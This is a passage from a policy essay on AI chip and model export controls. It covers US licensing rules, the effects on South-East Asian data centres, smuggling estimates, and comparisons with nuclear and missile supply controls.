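Borrowing matters more in South-East Asia than in the United States. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, finds that only 16 per cent of the region's data centres are self-built, compared with 48 per cent of American capacity. Landlords, who rely mainly on bank loans, own the rest and rent out space. The large American cloud companies can pay for much of their building from income. The companies that need a licence are therefore the ones less able to wait for it.

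BIS can reasonably answer that American courts can order a company in Seattle to hand over its records and can punish its managers. A Malaysian company's records and managers are harder to reach, and its owners may be hiding a Chinese partner. Garcia Herrero estimates that more than 45 per cent of data-centre capacity in Malaysia and Thailand has Chinese owners or tenants, though the figure is uncertain because the companies don't disclose their customers.

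But these reasons justify demanding more information from the Malaysian company, not denying it any way to qualify for the exemption. It could publish its ownership, accept American inspectors and use hardware that reports its location. The diffusion rule's national status was such a route, though it came with a cap. The November rule sets no cap, which is better for a company that gets its licences, but it offers no similar route to the exemption.

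Malaysia's own efforts didn't earn an exemption either. Since July 2025, according to EconoTimes, the country has required permits for American AI chips that leave or pass through it. Its customs service may have enforced the rule badly, and BIS may know of diverted shipments that it can't discuss in public. If so, BIS could tell the Malaysian government what enforcement would have to achieve, and exempt local companies once it met that standard.

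The rule is only a few weeks old, and its harm to local companies will depend on how quickly BIS grants licences. The first effects went beyond what the text requires. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Dell and Supermicro told customers in the region that they could not deliver servers already on order, and that banks put loans on hold. This halt may hurt American-owned sites too, but they will have an advantage when shipments resume, because sellers can supply them without waiting for a licence.

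### From chips to models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department went beyond hardware and required a licence to transfer Anthropic's two strongest models to foreign persons. Anthropic withdrew both models. The department lifted the requirement on 1 July, and Anthropic restored them.

The requirement could reach foreign engineers in California as well as customers in Paris. A developer that sells access online can't easily check the nationality of everyone who uses an account, including the employees of its business customers. Requiring a licence for foreign users can therefore stop a service altogether, even though the law doesn't restrict its American users.

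The diffusion rule's control on model weights had applied to every developer, but it exempted companies based in allied countries and did not restrict online use. The June order covered only one developer's products and applied to foreign persons generally, so a British hospital was in the same position as a Chinese laboratory. This treated foreigners more equally than the tiers would have, but it gave allies less security.

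Officials can defend acting on particular models. The amount of computation used in training is a crude measure of danger, and if a model turns out to have abilities nobody predicted, a general rule could take months. Customers abroad, however, can lose a service much faster than they can lose chips. If Washington refuses a Warsaw data centre's next order, the centre can keep running the chips it has, but it can't keep using a model on someone else's servers once the developer withdraws it.

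The same month, a separate executive order set out a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by Lawfare, an American legal publication, argues that the result amounts to licensing in practice.

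In November BIS deleted the diffusion rule's entry for model weights from its control list, so developers can no longer check a training threshold there to find out whether their models need a licence. The June episode shows that the government can still impose a licence requirement on a particular model at short notice.

### Which leaves more room for favouritism?

Published tiers make favouritism visible. Anyone could see that New Zealand was in the first tier and Portugal was not. Companies could plan for a known limit, and officials could not move a country to a better tier without publishing an amendment. Lobbyists would have had to focus on the drafting of the list, whereas individual licences give them a new opportunity with every large order.

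The 2025 tiers were a poor example of these advantages, because BIS never published the assessments behind them. A secret judgement about which countries are friends is still unfair when the result is published. Tiers also treat everyone in a country alike. A careful company in Portugal would have shared a cap with a careless one, although the careful company could have applied for national status.

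The argument for case-by-case decisions is that officials can judge each buyer by its conduct. An official who knows the buyer, the site and the planned use can approve a trustworthy company in a suspect country and refuse an untrustworthy one in a friendly country. Officials can also respond to new evidence without rewriting a worldwide rule. For example, a licensing officer should be able to consider the evidence against Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company accused of passing chips to China.

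That argument depends on officials applying the same test to each applicant, and outsiders have few ways to check whether they do. American law keeps licence applications confidential, so a company in Thailand that waits a year for an answer can't compare its application with G42's. The public learns about the deals that governments choose to announce. The law also largely prevents courts from reviewing export decisions.

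The deals since May 2025 give reason to doubt that all buyers face the same test. The Emirates offered investment, and the US government receives 25 per cent of the revenue from sales to China. Neither reduces the risk of diversion or misuse. An official who may weigh such offers has more ways to favour a buyer than one who must apply a published cap, even an arbitrary one. On balance, case-by-case decisions leave more room for favouritism than tiers, though they can produce better results when officials judge well.

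The November rule also has the faults of tiers. It lists countries without publishing the criteria for choosing them, and it gives American companies a fixed preference while leaving all others to case-by-case discretion. Publishing the security conditions and checking each company against them would keep most of the benefits of both methods. BIS had already written many of those conditions for national status in 2025, and it could offer them on the same terms to the company in Kuala Lumpur and the one in Seattle.

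## Do supply controls slow the spread of a technology?

The suppliers' case for export controls is weak if refused buyers soon get the technology anyway. Hardly anyone claims that the controls stop a determined government for good. People disagree about how long the controls delay such a government, and whether the delay affects weapons or ordinary industry.

### Could most countries build a centrifuge?

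The strongest evidence against nuclear controls concerns the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the uranium isotope used in bombs from the heavier, more common one. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly every state could build a basic 1960s design without foreign help or controlled materials.

Kemp, a former State Department adviser, studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and the engineering behind the machines. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, he also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. More than a dozen countries had developed centrifuges independently. Kemp concludes that the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, as once-advanced manufacturing tools became ordinary. Formerly secret American and British studies support this view. Hidden centrifuge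 plants are also very hard to detect.

A simple nuclear weapon needs roughly 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. Producing that much takes about 4,800 units of separative work, the industry's measure of enrichment effort. If a basic centrifuge does one unit a year, a state needs nearly 5,000 of them to make one bomb a year. According to Kemp, the state could make them all from uncontrolled materials, but it would still have to run a large engineering programme. Kemp thinks Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed at this because of their own political and bureaucratic weaknesses, but accepts that technology barriers can make such weaknesses worse.

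*Frustration and Delay* (Koch 2019) defends controls on the basis of their secondary effects. A government that is refused a part has to find another seller or make the part itself, which makes its programme slower and more expensive. Koch's later work on nine weapons programmes treats each as a series of decisions to speed up or retreat. On this view, delay matters because it gives leaders more chances to give up. It is hard to show why they gave up, since few records survive of what leaders said in private about secret programmes.

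The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Kemp asks what a competent state could build, while Koch asks what governments did when suppliers refused them. Controls may do little to stop a well-organised government but still delay a badly organised one. Kemp would rather reduce the threats and the desire for status that make governments want the bomb, but suppliers could do this and keep their controls.

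### What the Khan network shows

Governments have gone to great trouble to buy centrifuges, which suggests that building them may not be so easy. At a Carnegie event (2010), the researchers Matthew Kroenig and David Albright argued that weapons programmes rarely develop without help from other states, companies and smuggling networks.

Abdul Qadeer Khan's career is the best-known example. In the early 1970s Khan worked for a Dutch contractor of the enrichment company Urenco, then took centrifuge designs and supplier names home to Pakistan. Pakistan bought many of the parts from European companies. From the late 1980s Khan's network sold designs and equipment to Iran, and later to Libya and North Korea. It had some parts made in Malaysia and shipped goods through Dubai, both outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

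The network shows that sellers could easily get round the controls. But Iran and Libya bought a machine that, according to Kemp, they could have developed themselves, so they evidently expected buying to be quicker or safer.

Libya had only small groups of centrifuges working by October 2003, when Western governments intercepted a ship bound for Libya with parts. According to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, Britain and the United States persuaded Muammar Qaddafi to dismantle the programme, and most of the equipment went to the United States. Iran continued its programme and installed centrifuges underground at Natanz.

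Libya and Iran had the same supplier, which supports Kemp's view that organisation matters more than access. Libya's case also supports Koch's view, because its slow progress left time for the interception and the negotiations. Even Iran took nearly twenty years from its first purchase to enriching uranium at Natanz. Controls may explain part of the delay, but so may a war with Iraq and a period when Iran suspended the work.

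### Programmes that never began

Nobody can observe the same country with and without export controls. Comparing countries is also misleading if the controls affect which ones start a programme.

Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that sanctions seldom halt a programme already under way but can deter a government from starting one. In a hypothetical case, 20 governments want a bomb and the threat of sanctions deters 15 of them. The other five start programmes, and one later stops under sanctions. A study of only those five would find that sanctions work 20 per cent of the time, although they stopped 16 of the 20 governments.

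Supply controls may have a similar hidden effect. But their effect is just as easy to overestimate, because some of the 15 might never have gone ahead even without them. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges but didn't build weapons.

The effects of supply controls are also hard to separate from those of sanctions. In a set of reviews published by ISSF, Julia Macdonald notes that the Nuclear Suppliers Group appeared in the mid-1970s, at the same time as the sanctions that Miller studies. A government that gave up its programme after 1975 may have been responding to either.

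### Which missile programmes stopped

Missile programmes are easier to compare, because some ended and others survived under the same controls. In *Containing Missile Proliferation* (2003), Dinshaw Mistry compares the two groups. Argentina and Egypt gave up the Condor II, a missile they were developing with Iraq and with help from European companies. South Africa ended its long-range rocket programme, while India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and North Korea continued theirs.

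The countries that stopped needed foreign technology or good relations with Washington, and usually both. Most of those that continued had dangerous enemies, and they had either a strong domestic industry or a supplier outside the Missile Technology Control Regime. Controls therefore seem to have worked best when combined with political pressure on governments that could give in without much risk. Domestic politics also played a part, as Argentina had returned to civilian rule and South Africa was ending apartheid.

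Pollack (2011) reviewed missile policy and concluded that the two most effective measures were diplomacy to tighten export controls, which reduced supply, and pressure on importers, which reduced demand. But Iran, North Korea and Syria were still deploying more missiles and moving from liquid to solid fuel.

Countries that buy missiles can learn to make them and then sell them to others. Ellis (2001) studied Russia, China and North Korea as suppliers in *Beyond Nonproliferation* and found that the usual controls barely affected this trade, though they sometimes slowed it or made it more expensive. North Korea sold missiles to Pakistan and Iran, and Salisbury notes that the country's own programme advanced greatly despite one of the most extensive sanctions regimes in history.

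### India's twenty-year rocket engine

India's attempt to buy cryogenic rocket engines is the clearest case of a refusal followed by a long delay. These engines burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, which give more thrust for their weight than other common propellants, so a rocket can lift heavier satellites to high orbits. In 1991 India's space agency agreed to buy engines, and the technology to make more, from the Russian agency Glavkosmos.

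After the American sanctions of 1992, Russia agreed in 1993 to withhold the technology and sell only finished engines. India began its own engine project in 1994. It flew a rocket with a Russian engine in 2001, but its first flight with an Indian one failed in April 2010. The next flight with an Indian engine succeeded on 5 January 2014, more than twenty years after Russia withdrew the technology.

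The refusal explains only part of that time. Japan took about nine years to develop its first engine of this kind, which flew in 1986, so India would probably have needed years even with fewer restrictions. The Russian engines also made the work less urgent. But learning from a working design is usually quicker than starting without one, so the refusal probably delayed India by several years.

The refusal did much less to slow India's missiles. Liquid hydrogen boils at about −253°C, so a rocket that uses it can't be kept fuelled for months. India's long-range missiles burn solid fuel, and in 2012 it tested one that could fly more than 5,000 km, two years before the cryogenic engine worked. The refusal delayed India's satellite launches and forced it to pay foreign companies to launch its heavier satellites. This supports the recipients' complaint that controls hold back peaceful industry,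 though the United States could not be sure in 1992 what else India would learn from the Russian technology.

### How many AI chips reach China illegally

Sellers can count chips more easily than know-how, but smugglers don't report their sales. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines two methods and gives its result in H100-equivalents, each with the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

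One of Epoch's methods starts with chips allegedly diverted from legitimate supply chains, which totalled about 282,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to indictments and press investigations. Nearly 90 per cent came from two cases, one involving Megaspeed and the other employees of the server maker Supermicro. Epoch assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of all smuggling. That would imply a total of 1.1 million, but Epoch discounted the allegations because courts hadn't tested most of them and some chips may never have reached China. Its median estimate from this method was 530,000.

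The other method starts with sellers inside China. Epoch multiplied the likely number of dealers in 2024, between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who did not use dealers. The median estimate was 700,000.

Together the methods give a median of 660,000 and a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is equivalent to about a third of China's AI computing power. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of that computing power.

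Earlier estimates are similar. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and a ChinaTalk analyst estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The three estimates are not independent, because the ChinaTalk estimate started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed part of its method from CNAS.

Trade records provide separate evidence about smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Two countries' trade figures can differ for innocent reasons, but large-scale smuggling would produce a gap like this one of more than $3 billion.

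### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to reporting that Epoch cites. Nvidia found equipment containing about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, because most of them seem to have been newer chips. Epoch allows that none may have reached China.

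American officials were slow to act on their suspicions. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 but didn't ask Nvidia for records until May 2025. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American agents inspected a site in Singapore with local police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal inquiry. House Democrats have asked whether officials halted the original investigation.

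In December 2026 prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company. The indictment alleges that he conspired to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China (CBS News, *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China*, 2026). Prosecutors say he was acting on Megaspeed's behalf (Scripps News, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). No court has tested the charge.

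The controls could still have had an effect even if every allegation in the case is true. Epoch notes that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. A Chinese company that pays double gets half the computing power for its money and risks getting no warranty or repairs. This price difference is some of the best direct evidence that the controls impose a burden.

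### Renting instead of importing

These smuggling estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies use over the internet, a practice that was mostly legal until the rule of November 2026. ChinaTalk's 2026 analysis *How Much Compute Does China Have?* therefore counts both the chips inside China and those it can rent elsewhere.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available to rent. If Chinese companies rented 5% of those, they would have access to 450,000, more than two thirds of Epoch's median estimate of the number smuggled. The real share is hard to establish because cloud companies seldom name their customers.

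American officials can learn from a customs form that servers were shipped to Johor, but not who logs in to them from Shanghai. The November rule makes the operator responsible for knowing who those users are. The rule is too recent for anyone to measure its effect.

### A large shortage of chips, a small gap in models

China has far less AI computing power than the United States, even counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China about 10 per cent, including chips made in China. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* says that share had been falling.

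China's domestic chip production has not closed the gap with the United States. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, the figure could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one.

How much of this shortage the controls caused depends on how many chips China would have bought without them. Epoch's figures imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. If it would otherwise have bought 10 per cent of the 20 million sold, it would have had 2 million, so the controls made little difference. At 25 per cent, it would have had 5 million, which means the controls cut its stock by more than 60 per cent. China also limited its own supply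 in 2025 by restricting imports of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that Washington had allowed again.

The gap between the best Chinese and American models is much smaller. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. In November 2026 a group of senators cited estimates of six to nine months.

By a rough calculation, China is much further behind the United States in AI chips than in AI models. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The United States has received about 7.2 times as much computing power as China. If China's purchases grew at the worldwide rate, they would take about 26 months to reach the amount the United States buys today (ln 7.2 ÷ ln 2.5 = 2.15 years). China's best models are about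 six to nine months behind.

Copying probably explains part of the difference. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Just Security quotes a disclosure that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote programs to collect answers from American models and used third-party services to get around OpenAI's restrictions. Chinese developers can also read published research and rent chips abroad. American companies use many of their chips to serve customers rather than to train models.

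The controls have probably made it harder for Chinese companies to run models for large numbers of users than to train a good one. Without controls, there might have been no gap, or Chinese developers might have worked less hard on efficiency and been further behind. We can't tell which from the present gap.

### Why a delay runs out

Sytsma uses an economic model, published by RAND in August 2026, to explain why controls on AI can weaken even if nobody relaxes them. In the model, actors try to acquire a capability when it is worth more to them than it costs. Once a leading developer has demonstrated the capability, reproducing it becomes cheaper as chips and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. More actors then find it worth acquiring. If the number that governments will tolerate stays the same, enforcers have to stop more actors.

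In a hypothetical example, a capability costs $1 billion to reproduce, and the cost halves every year. Each halving doubles the number of actors who find the capability worth acquiring. An export control quadruples the cost.

| Year | Cost without the control | Interested actors | Cost with the control | Interested actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 million | 1 | $4,000 million | 0 |
| 2 | $250 million | 4 | $1,000 million | 1 |
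| 4 | $62.5 million | 16 | $250 million | 4 |
| 6 | $15.6 million | 64 | $62.5 million | 16 |
| 8 | $3.9 million | 256 | $15.6 million | 64 |

The supply control delays the spread by two years, because the cost halves each year and has to halve twice to cancel a fourfold increase. If the authorities can watch 50 actors, the number with the capability exceeds that limit in the sixth year without the control and in the eighth with it. An eightfold increase in cost would add only one more year of delay.

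Based on the model, governments could get more from the delay in two ways. They can use enforcement methods that don't become much more expensive as the number of actors grows. They can also use the time to prepare defences and to control whatever else an attacker needs to turn an AI model's help into harm. For a biological weapon, that might mean laboratory materials, which may stay scarce after such AI models have become common.

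Sytsma's framework is deliberately simple and doesn't measure how long the delay lasts for any real capability. It also describes a fixed capability, as does Kemp's argument, in which the 1960s centrifuge stayed the same while the tools for making it became ordinary. A government might care more about staying ahead. A rival that always gets last year's models has still not caught up, although those models may already be dangerous.

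The length of the delay also depends on how many other routes a buyer has. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models a developer that withholds an AI model while others try to get an equivalent by theft, distillation or waiting for a rival to publish one. Each route has a rate, the expected number of successes per year, and the rates add up. In Commey's baseline, a sophisticated adversary has a total rate of 0.95, so it waits 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05 years, on average. If distillation contributed 0.4 to that total, a figure invented here for illustration, blocking it would leave 0.55 and lengthen the average wait to about 1.8 years.

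Ordinary defenders, such as volunteers who maintain widely used software, have fewer ways to get the model. In Commey's baseline they wait 1.43 years, so withholding the model delays them longer than it delays the adversary. This estimate depends on assumed rates, and Commey doesn't conclude that developers should publish everything, because publication also helps casual criminals who have no other way to get the model.

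### What makes a technology easier to control

The cases suggest that a few physical and commercial features matter more than how strict the rules are.

| Technology | Makers | How easy it is to hide | Copying | Use from another country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment centrifuges | Many for most parts | A plant can be hidden | Possible with an old design and skilled engineers | Impossible |
| Large missiles | More since former buyers began exporting | Tests are visible | Slow, but several countries have done it | Impossible |
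| AI chips | One to three companies at many stages | Chips are easy to hide, large data centres are not | Extremely difficult | Easy |
| Model weights | A few at the frontier | Very easy | Almost free once someone has the file | Easy |

Having few manufacturers helps supply controls most. Belfield's comparison of manufacturers showed that chips are easier to control than nuclear goods by this measure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that large training runs need buildings and power supplies that outsiders can detect, and that officials can measure computing power.

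Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but this is of limited help in enforcing export controls. Smugglers move the servers one shipment at a time, and people can use a data centre remotely without moving any hardware. Controls on centrifuges had the same weakness, since Khan's suppliers could ship the parts separately as ordinary industrial goods.

Rapid improvement makes it easier to preserve a lead because stockpiled and stolen chips become obsolete. But it also lowers the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability, which makes it harder to prevent others from gaining a particular dangerous capability.

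The number of makers may not stay small either. Ansari warns that other countries may build their own chip industries before better enforcement tools are ready. Existing controls rely on officials knowing where a chip goes after its sale and what its owner does with it, but provide no way to find out. Chips that measure and report their own use could help. Ansari cites estimates that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to come into use. If work began at the end of 2026, they would become widespread between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034.
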